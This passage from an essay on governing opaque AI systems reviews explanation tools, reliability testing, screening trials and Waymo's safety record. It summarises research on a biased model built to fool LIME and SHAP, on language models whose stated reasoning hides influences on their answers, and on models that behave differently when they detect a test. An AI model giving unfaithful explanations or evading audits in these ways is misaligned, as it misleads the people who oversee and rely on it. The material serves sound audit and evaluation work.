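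Some critics of these systems accept part of this reply. Mukundan and colleagues want equal scrutiny of human procedures. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues, including Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, treat introducing a predictive system as a change of policy. They would compare it with what officials would decide without the system, as the blog post *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) explains.

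In Amsterdam that comparison favoured refusal, because the model led to more investigations without being much better at choosing them. It could easily favour acceptance in a hospital whose new system misses fewer cancers.

A public body that refuses one system can still change its old process. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If that system picked the wrong person, they might get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

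## Whether explanations of opaque systems can be trusted

The four views differ partly over whether explanation tools can be trusted. If a tool could reliably show why an opaque model flagged a claim, an official could challenge a bad reason almost as easily as with a scorecard, and there would be less need to insist on interpretable models. The British guidance on black boxes assumes that some tools are good enough for this, but Rudin doubts it. An explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the output. Officials cannot judge this by how sensible an explanation sounds, because a tool may give a sensible explanation for an output that the model produced for a strange reason.

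### How the tools work

LIME takes one case, makes many slightly altered copies of it, runs the opaque model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give the formula. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g).

Here f is the opaque model and x′ is an altered copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original case, and Ω(g) penalizes the use of many inputs. The simple model g is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. If the income mismatch gets a weight of 20 and the new bank account gets 5, the mismatch mattered more to scores for claims like this one. These input weights depend on how LIME alters the claim and what it counts as close, and its designers chose both by rule of thumb.

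SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of inputs, v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how far the output moves when input i appears.

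Suppose the benefits office's neural network scores claims from 0 to 100 and uses only two facts about a claimant.

| Facts known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Income mismatch only | 30 |
| New bank account only | 14 |
| Both | 50 |

The mismatch adds 20 points if it comes first (30 − 10) and 36 if it comes second (50 − 14), so its Shapley value is the average, 28. The new account adds 4 or 20, so its value is 12. The two values add up to the 40 points between the starting score and the final one. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so SHAP normally estimates the values from a sample, although an exact calculation is quick for models built from decision trees.

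A Shapley value, such as the 12 here, is one fact's share of the credit for the score. It does not predict how much the score would change if that fact were different. If the claimant had kept her old account, her score would have been 30, which is 20 points lower, not 12.

A larger difficulty is how to treat a fact as "not known" when the network needs a value for every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common methods. SHAP can fill the gap with values drawn at random from other claims, or only from claims that resemble this one in the facts already revealed. The two methods agree in general only if the facts are unrelated to each other.

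Suppose a different network ignores bank accounts and gives 50 points for an income mismatch and none otherwise. A fifth of all claims have a mismatch, so the average score is 10, but among people with new accounts 60% of claims have one. For a claimant with both a new account and a mismatch, random filling gives the account a Shapley value of 0 and the mismatch 40. With the other method, learning about the new account raises the expected score from 10 to 30, so the account gets 10 and the mismatch gets 30. Both calculations are correct, but a claimant who received the second would think the office had held her new account against her. Sarpong and Commey conclude that anyone who reports a Shapley value without naming the method has not reported a definite quantity.

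### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the facts that would have changed the result, such as "if you had kept your old bank account, we would not have checked your claim". Most people find it easier to understand than a list of weights, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the fact and running the model again. In the first example above, this explanation would be true if the office checked claims that scored 40 or more.

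A decision usually has several true explanations, so an explanation can be true and still be unhelpful. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a 25-year-old who earns €25,000 and is refused a loan. The model would have approved a 35-year-old earning €65,000, and also a 70-year-old earning €25,000. The second case changes only the applicant's age, so a tool that prefers few changes would choose it, though it is no use to a 25-year-old.

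A lender can exploit this choice. In another of their examples, a lender tells a woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, but it broke that rule to hide the discrimination.

Hinns and colleagues used census data and a common counterfactual tool to test whether an auditor could detect a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and knew the provider's stated rule, which was to change as few facts as possible. None of the explanations for the first ten people looked wrong, but eight of the first 100 broke the rule. The search that avoided those attributes changed fewer facts than the unrestricted search in 25 of a further 100 comparisons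 of average results, because the tool searches at random and stops at the first change that works. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have almost no chance of detecting the provider's restriction.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend controlling how organisations produce explanations instead of trying to detect manipulation afterwards. A benefits office could fix the tool, its random settings and the rule for choosing among counterfactuals before seeing any results. It could also rerun the model with each sensitive fact changed, which would have exposed the lender straight away.

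### Checking the fit and removing inputs

The ICO suggests "fidelity" as the main goal for explanation tools, meaning that they should approximate the system's behaviour reliably and accurately. An assessor can measure how often the tool's simple model gives the same result as the real system on new cases, though the ICO does not set a pass mark. A poor fit is good evidence against the explanation, but a good fit is much weaker evidence for it. If the benefits office's network flags 2% of claims, a simple model that never flags anyone will agree with it 98% of the time and explain nothing. Even a simple model that agrees on the flagged claims may rely on different facts that are correlated with the ones the network used.

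Another test is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. It should change more than when the assessor removes inputs at random. But a claim with the income removed, or a scan with a grey square in the middle, is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the case is unusual. Researchers can avoid this problem by deleting the inputs from all the training data and training a new model. If the new model predicts nearly as well, the deleted inputs were not essential. Retraining is expensive, however, and the new model may have learned to use other facts that carry the same information, so the result partly reflects the data rather than the model the office wants to explain.

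### A biased model that looked fair

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest supplier could exploit those unrealistic cases. Using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, they built a model that decided whether a defendant was high-risk solely by race. They then trained a second model to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create. The finished system used race to judge records that looked real and an irrelevant, made-up fact to judge records that looked altered.

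LIME ranked the made-up fact as most important for every defendant in the test set, although race had decided every case. SHAP was harder to fool. The trick moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants when the system used one made-up fact, and for 67% when it used two. The system built to fool SHAP also matched the original racist model on only 91% of defendants. Systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, which is a reason for an assessor to use more than one tool.

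This experiment is several years old, but the weakness remains. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from 2026, cites a proof that such disguises remain possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model. In the experiment, an auditor who compared the predictions for Black and white defendants would have seen the bias at once. That supports Krishnan's advice to test for discrimination directly.

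Some tests for catching bad explanations fail for the same reason the explanations do. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on three datasets and tested whether common measures would score the true explanation above the false one. One measure, which alters the inputs an explanation marks as important and checks that the output changes, was wrong in three of ten comparisons. Another, which alters the supposedly unimportant inputs and checks that the output stays the same, was wrong in seven.

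Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, was right in all ten. It uses only real cases. For each person, it takes the facts ranked most important in the explanation, finds the people most similar in those facts, and checks whether the model's results for them predict its result for this person. On the Broward County data, race predicted the model's results about 99% of the time and the made-up fact about 74%. AXE should be useful against this kind of disguise, but its inventors ran the test, and they used simple models that each relied on a single fact. AXE could also give wrong results when facts go together. If nearly everyone with a new bank account also had an income mismatch, AXE would give a high score to an explanation based on the new account, even if the model did not use that fact.

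### Heat maps and randomised models

Many tools for explaining image systems produce a heat map that highlights the parts of the picture that mattered. The simplest kind measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This can miss important pixels when the output has already levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of an output 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 its slope is only 0.034, so the map would show x as nearly irrelevant although it produced the whole result. Other methods start from a blank or blurred image and add up the slopes on the way to the actual one, but the resulting map depends on which starting image the developer chose.

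In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that any heat map should pass. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically during this process. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an ordinary edge detector does without any training. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change.

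In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real link between images and labels to learn. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A radiologist who saw a similar map of a tumour could reasonably conclude that the network had recognised it.

Later work made these verdicts less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a published list of good and bad methods, and should run the test on the kind of images it uses. Even then, passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, and the map could still be wrong.

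### Planting a known reason

The most direct test is to train a model whose reason for its answers the assessor already knows. The hospital could add a small mark to the corner of most cancer images in a training set, train a copy of the network on that set, and confirm that adding the mark to a healthy image makes the copy report cancer. A faithful heat map should then highlight the mark. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar method for text, where researchers plant particular words and check whether a tool ranks them near the top.

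Unlike in real cases, the assessor in this test knows the right answer, but has to guess which kinds of fault to plant. A tool that finds a bright mark in one corner of a scan may miss a faint pattern that one make of scanner leaves across the whole image, and that could be the problem the hospital needs to know about. The hospital should plant several kinds of fault, including subtle ones, and be cautious about relying on the tool to find any kind it has not tried.

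### Repeating the run and comparing tools

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP involve chance, so an assessor should run them several times on the same case, and again after changing trivial details. If the main reason for flagging a claim changes from run to run, the office should not send that reason to the claimant. Consistent explanations can still be wrong, as the unchanging maps from Guided Backpropagation were.

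Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. The researchers also compared six tools on four datasets. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.

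For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they divided the picture into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, respondents either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite tool, or did not know.

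Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the tools measure different things. They would have an assessor first check that both tools explain the same output, divide the inputs in the same way, treat missing facts alike and use the same starting point, and then rule out sampling error. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is evidence about the model. This is a good defence of the tools for specialist use, but it is less help to a caseworker who has to tell a claimant the main reason for a decision, because she needs to know which of these technical questions the claimant was asking.

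Agreement is not proof either, since two tools can share a weakness. Both LIME and SHAP test the model on artificial cases, for example.

### What language models write about themselves

Large language models can explain their answers in plain English, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. However, a model produces these explanations in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the calculation behind the answer.

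To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers plant something in the prompt that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by suggesting a wrong answer in the question. This lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models usually argued plausibly for the wrong answer without mentioning the suggestion.

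Newer models that reason at length did better but still left out a great deal. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), inserted hints into questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Companies have since replaced both models, so these rates should not be applied to current ones, but a public body can easily repeat the test. The benefits office could submit pairs of letters that differ only in the claimant's name and, where the assessments differ, check whether the model mentions the name as a reason. The test can reveal only the influences that the office thinks to test for.

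The alternative is to trace the calculation inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, a correct method that children learn at school but not the one it had used. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

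Tracing has already had practical uses, including in a 2025 safety audit of a Claude model. But in May 2026 Orgad and colleagues found that much of the research still used small models and simplified tasks, often predicting a single word. Most methods need access to the model's weights, which the makers of many leading models do not release. A public body that buys a closed model would have to ask the supplier to do the tracing and rely on the supplier's account of the results. The field also has no agreed standard of success, and its findings can be hard to use. Learning that two layers of a network interact does not tell a radiologist whether a diagnosis depended on a medically relevant feature.

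### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation is of limited use if it does not help people make better decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to their combined performance. Because this result is an average over many tasks and tools, some explanations may have improved performance while others worsened it.

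A medical experiment shows why the average could be so small. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. A good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray and should have exposed the bias. The small improvement could have been due to chance.

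An explanation can also raise overall accuracy while causing caseworkers to miss more of a model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 claims, and caseworkers accept 80% of its correct results and 40% of its wrong ones. They make 78 correct decisions, accepting 72 correct results and rejecting 6 wrong ones. An explanation that makes them more trusting might raise these rates to 90% and 50%. They would then make 86 correct decisions (81 + 5), but catch five of the model's ten errors instead of six. An office that relies on explanations as a safeguard should report the results for right and wrong outputs separately.

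Explanations may still be useful for other reasons. For example, a developer can use a heat map to find a fault that a busy clinician would overlook, and can spend a week investigating it. Sarpong and Commey note that trials with experts doing their real work are rare, although such trials are often the most relevant to a decision.

### A pass mark for each use

An accepted measure of faithfulness, with a minimum score for each use, would make the dispute much easier to settle. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that no measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete is universally accepted. Existing measures often conflict, and Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which the explanation method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish explanations. It would make the assumptions visible, but would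 not show a regulator whether a tool was good enough.

The standard should depend on what the explanation is for. If the benefits office tells a claimant that keeping her old bank account would have avoided a check, that statement has to be true in every case, and the office can confirm it by rerunning the model with the old account. The office should also have to show her any sensitive fact that would alone have changed the result. A ranked list of the main reasons needs a different test. The tool that produces the list should have to identify reasons deliberately planted in models like the one the office uses, including models built to deceive the tool.

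A hospital that uses heat maps only to direct a radiologist's attention could accept a lower score, provided the radiologist still examines the whole image. If the hospital relies on them to detect when the network is responding to the scanner instead of the tumour, they should have to reveal this fault in nearly every test. Otherwise, they would add little to what the hospital already knows from counting missed cancers on each make of scanner.

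## How much reliability testing can prove

A public body can count a model's mistakes even when nobody can read the model and its explanations are doubtful. This evidence, from tests, trials and field data, can replace inspection for estimating how often the system will be wrong on cases like those it has already handled. It is a poor replacement for inspection on other cases. An official who can read a scorecard can work out what it will do with a claim unlike any the office has seen, but with an opaque system she has to run the claim through it to find out.

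### The rule of three

Suppose a pensions office is considering an opaque system that matches death notices to pension records and stops the payments. The worst error is to cut off someone who is alive, and the office will accept this at most once in 10,000 notices. It runs the system on n old notices and finds no such error.

If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

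(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If a system handles n test cases without an error, a public body can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 error-free cases, the public body can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the public body needs about 30,000 error-free cases, or about 47,000 cases if the system makes one error.

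A system that fails on average once in 10,000 cases would still pass the 30,000-case test about one time in 20. The calculation also depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real tests.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The cases are independent | The supplier makes 30,000 test notices by slightly altering 100 originals | The office may learn little more than it would from 100 cases, which support a bound of only 3% |
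| The cases match those in real use | The test leaves out people who share a name and birth date with someone else, although 2% of real notices concern such people | The system could get all of these wrong and still pass |
| The checkers notice every failure | They overlook half of the wrong matches | The bound doubles to 6/n |
| The office sees every test | The supplier tests 20 versions, each of which fails once in 10,000 cases, and reports only a clean run | There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes |
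| The system stays the same | The supplier changes the model after the test | The clean run is weak evidence about the new version |

Repairing a program can invalidate the evidence from an earlier failure-free run. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

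### Failures too rare to test for

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly interested in software whose failure could kill many people. The usual requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that the program will survive another t hours is

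t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. For even odds that the program will last another billion hours, the observer must already have watched it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing first exposes the faults that cause errors most often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A developer's good record gives only limited assurance. If ten earlier projects all met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Separate teams can write several versions of a program so that one works when another fails, but the versions tend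 to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all this evidence together would still not be enough.

Engineers can test a bridge with a heavy load and infer that it will hold a lighter one. Software tests do not support this kind of inference, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. This is true of ordinary programs as well as neural networks, but the developers of an ordinary program can at least read the code that handles an untested input.

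Later writers often cited this work as if it had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its buyer can afford. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but the simulation may be unrealistic, and the program that marks the answers may be incorrect. If the evidence falls short, officials can refuse the system, use it with limited confidence or openly set a lower requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regard lowering the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise as a technical finding.

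Most public services need far less reliability testing than aviation does. The pensions office can probably find 30,000 old death notices to test its system on. If a cancer-screening system misses 12% of cancers, a hospital can measure that error rate well with about a thousand known cases. The limit on what testing can prove matters when a single failure could be a catastrophe, or when failures are so rare that everyone would expect a clean record anyway.

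### Why most flags can be wrong

A public body has enough data to measure common errors, but a supplier's summary of that data can easily mislead it. Suppose a national agency handles a million benefit claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
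| **Honest** | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15%, are correct. False flags outnumber true ones because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among honest claimants affects many people.

The supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,500 of the million claims correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Accuracy counts every correct decision equally, and nearly all the correct decisions here are decisions not to flag honest people.

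The supplier's test data can also make the flags look much more accurate than they will be in use. If half of the test claims were fraudulent, 95% of the same model's flags would be correct. Amsterdam's training data for Smart Check was similarly skewed. An agency should therefore ask what share of flags will be correct at the rate of fraud it expects. At the expected rate in this example, the share of honest claims flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct.

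The example assumes that the agency knows its model catches 90% of fraud. To find out, it would have to investigate some claims the model did not flag. If it checked 3,000 of these at random and found three frauds, its best estimate would be that the model misses about 940 a year. Because three is a small number, the 95% range is wide, from about 200 to 2,750, which means the model might be catching anywhere from 77% to 98% of fraud. The agency would have checked 2,997 honest people to learn this, so it would need to make the checks as light as possible.

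### Stored cases and new hospitals

The cheapest test uses held-out data, past cases that the developers kept out of training. It shows whether the model has learned something general or just memorised its examples. Researchers can also try a finished product on stored cases from an organisation that might use it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes such a test on mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS screening centres. Two people normally read each mammogram, and others settle any disagreements. When AI replaced the second reader, the final results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%.

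The researchers had years of follow-up data on the women, so they could also count cancers that were missed at the time. The AI had spotted some of these, but the people settling the disagreements overruled it. Testing the AI alone would therefore have overstated how useful it was in the whole process.

Held-out cases usually come from the same places as the training data and share its quirks. External validation tests the model on people, places or periods other than those it was built on. A well-known failure involved a sepsis warning system from Epic, which supplies medical records software to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the system on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 76% to 83%, but at Michigan it was 63%. The system raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of those alerts were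 right, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

A later evaluation at the same university, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, suggested that the system could look better than it was because it was partly detecting that doctors already suspected an infection. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, the system did little better than chance. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures should not be applied to the current version. They are still a good reason to distrust a supplier's figures until someone else has checked them.

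Published averages have a similar weakness. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI that reads mammograms without human help and reports an average AUC of about 89%. But the prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site would probably fall, runs from 73%, which is poor, to 96%, which is excellent. Neither publication year nor study design explained the spread, so a hospital cannot tell from the literature which result to expect.

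### Running the system without acting on it

A hospital can next run the system on new patients without showing anyone the results, which is called silent running. This can expose problems that tests on stored data can miss, such as images that arrive in the wrong format or patients who differ from those of five years ago. It places no burden on patients, but it creates an awkward situation if the system reports a likely cancer that both radiologists have missed.

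ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, avoided this problem. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. The AI could add cases for discussion but not remove them. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading.

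A public body can use the same approach elsewhere if a second review does little harm. It is less suitable for fraud checks, where each extra flag may burden an honest person. Testing large language models requires further care because they may behave differently when they detect a test.

### The MASAI trial

Testing a system on stored cases or running it silently cannot show what happens once staff act on its results. Preece and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs from its impact, and note that good accuracy figures do not show whether it is having the right effect on an organisation. The best way to measure impact is a randomised trial, which selects by chance who gets the new system, so that the groups being compared should otherwise be alike.

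The main example in screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, with interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after screening missed them. Counting them is a harder test than counting the cancers that screening finds, because a system could raise the second count by finding small tumours that would never have caused harm.

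| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the trial did not prove that AI reduces them. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, a limit set in advance, and it met that standard fairly narrowly. The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

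*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. Since patients did at least about as well, a programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system for that reduction, without anyone having to explain how the network reached its scores.

These results apply to one product, used in one way, in one country. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for letting AI clear women by itself. A much larger British trial, EDITH, should show how well the findings hold in another health service. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

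### Watching for drift

A system that passes a trial can still get worse as its data or surroundings change, a problem called drift. Britain's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, tells departments to monitor live systems for drift and to retest whenever the model or its data changes. It also recommends tracking versions, because otherwise departments cannot reproduce a problem or tell when it began.

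Staff can monitor a system's inputs, its outputs or the eventual outcomes. Inputs give the earliest warning. A hospital might notice that images have become brighter since a scanner update, although it will not know whether this affects the network's results. Outputs are also quick to check. A benefits office that receives about 8,300 claims a month and normally flags 2% should expect about 167 flags, and chance alone will seldom take the number below 130 or above 205. A month with 260 flags needs investigating. But the total could stay at 167 while the model starts flagging different people, so the office should also track the number of flags in each group.

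Outcomes are the only direct evidence of errors, and they arrive late. Suppose a hospital's system normally misses 100 of 800 cancers a year, and drift raises this to 120. Chance alone can move the yearly figure by about 18 in either direction, so the hospital would need a full year of cases to be fairly sure anything had changed. It might then wait another two years for the missed cancers to appear.

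Rerunning the system on a fixed set of old images immediately shows the effect of software changes, but not of new scanners, because the old images stay the same. To detect that kind of drift sooner, the hospital could have two radiologists read a random sample of new images without the system and compare the results.

Field results also need a fair comparison. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These results are encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of new equipment or a change in who attends.

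### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has more field data than almost any other operator of an opaque system. Its cars rely heavily on neural networks, so regulators judge them mainly by what happens on the road. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes over 271 million driverless miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

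Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. It is less certain whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. But TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to that average.

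California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's statement that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

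The ban is consistent with Waymo's good average. A count of injury crashes does not include a car that drives among road workers without hitting them. Closures also make up so little of the total distance that Waymo's cars could misread most of them with little effect on the average. The three cars on Route 101 ran the same software and made the same mistake, so their errors were not independent. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June after more than a dozen similar incursions, so the earlier fix had not solved the problem.

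Even Waymo's record is short for measuring the rarest harms. If its cars had driven 271 million miles without a death, the rule of three would still put the upper bound at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the rate for all American traffic.

The regulator limited the ban to the conditions in which the system had failed, and Waymo's cars still run on city streets. Before lifting the ban, the regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Another 100 million ordinary miles would not prove this. To show that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures by mistake, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 varied closures without an error, all after its latest fix. If engineers could inspect the network and see why it misread a row of cones, they could look for other arrangements it would misread, without waiting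 for a car to encounter one.

### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

A public body with results from several kinds of test still has to decide what to conclude from them. One way to do this is with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Assurance cases have long been common in the nuclear industry, where regulators expect operators to show why a plant is safe.

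Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why this is harder for AI. Developers often have no full specification of what the system should do, so testers may not be able to define a failure. Opacity makes hazards hard to foresee. If a system keeps learning in use, its operator would have to show that every possible change was safe, which Adelard thinks is usually infeasible. The report recommends examining the whole system around the model before analysing the model itself.

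Looking at the whole system can make very low failure rates easier to prove. Suppose a neural network steers a robot that carries nuclear material, and a simple mechanical stop keeps the robot in its lane. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the stop fails once in 10,000 uses, the two should fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could support those figures with about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous error and 30,000 tests of the stop without a failure. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the network and the stop fail independently, so the stop must not rely on the same sensors as the network.

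In the cross-government framework, testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it, and assurance gives people grounds for confidence. A short case for the hospital's screening system, using its earlier test on two makes of scanner, might look like this.

| Part | What the hospital would write |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | On images from make A scanners, with a radiologist also reading each image, the system will lead to no more missed cancers than current practice |
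| **Argument** | The system misses fewer cancers than radiologists on similar images, and the radiologist can still find a cancer that the system misses |
| **Evidence** | On 1,200 known cancers, the system missed 12% and radiologists 15%; in a pilot, radiologists using the system found at least as many cancers as before |
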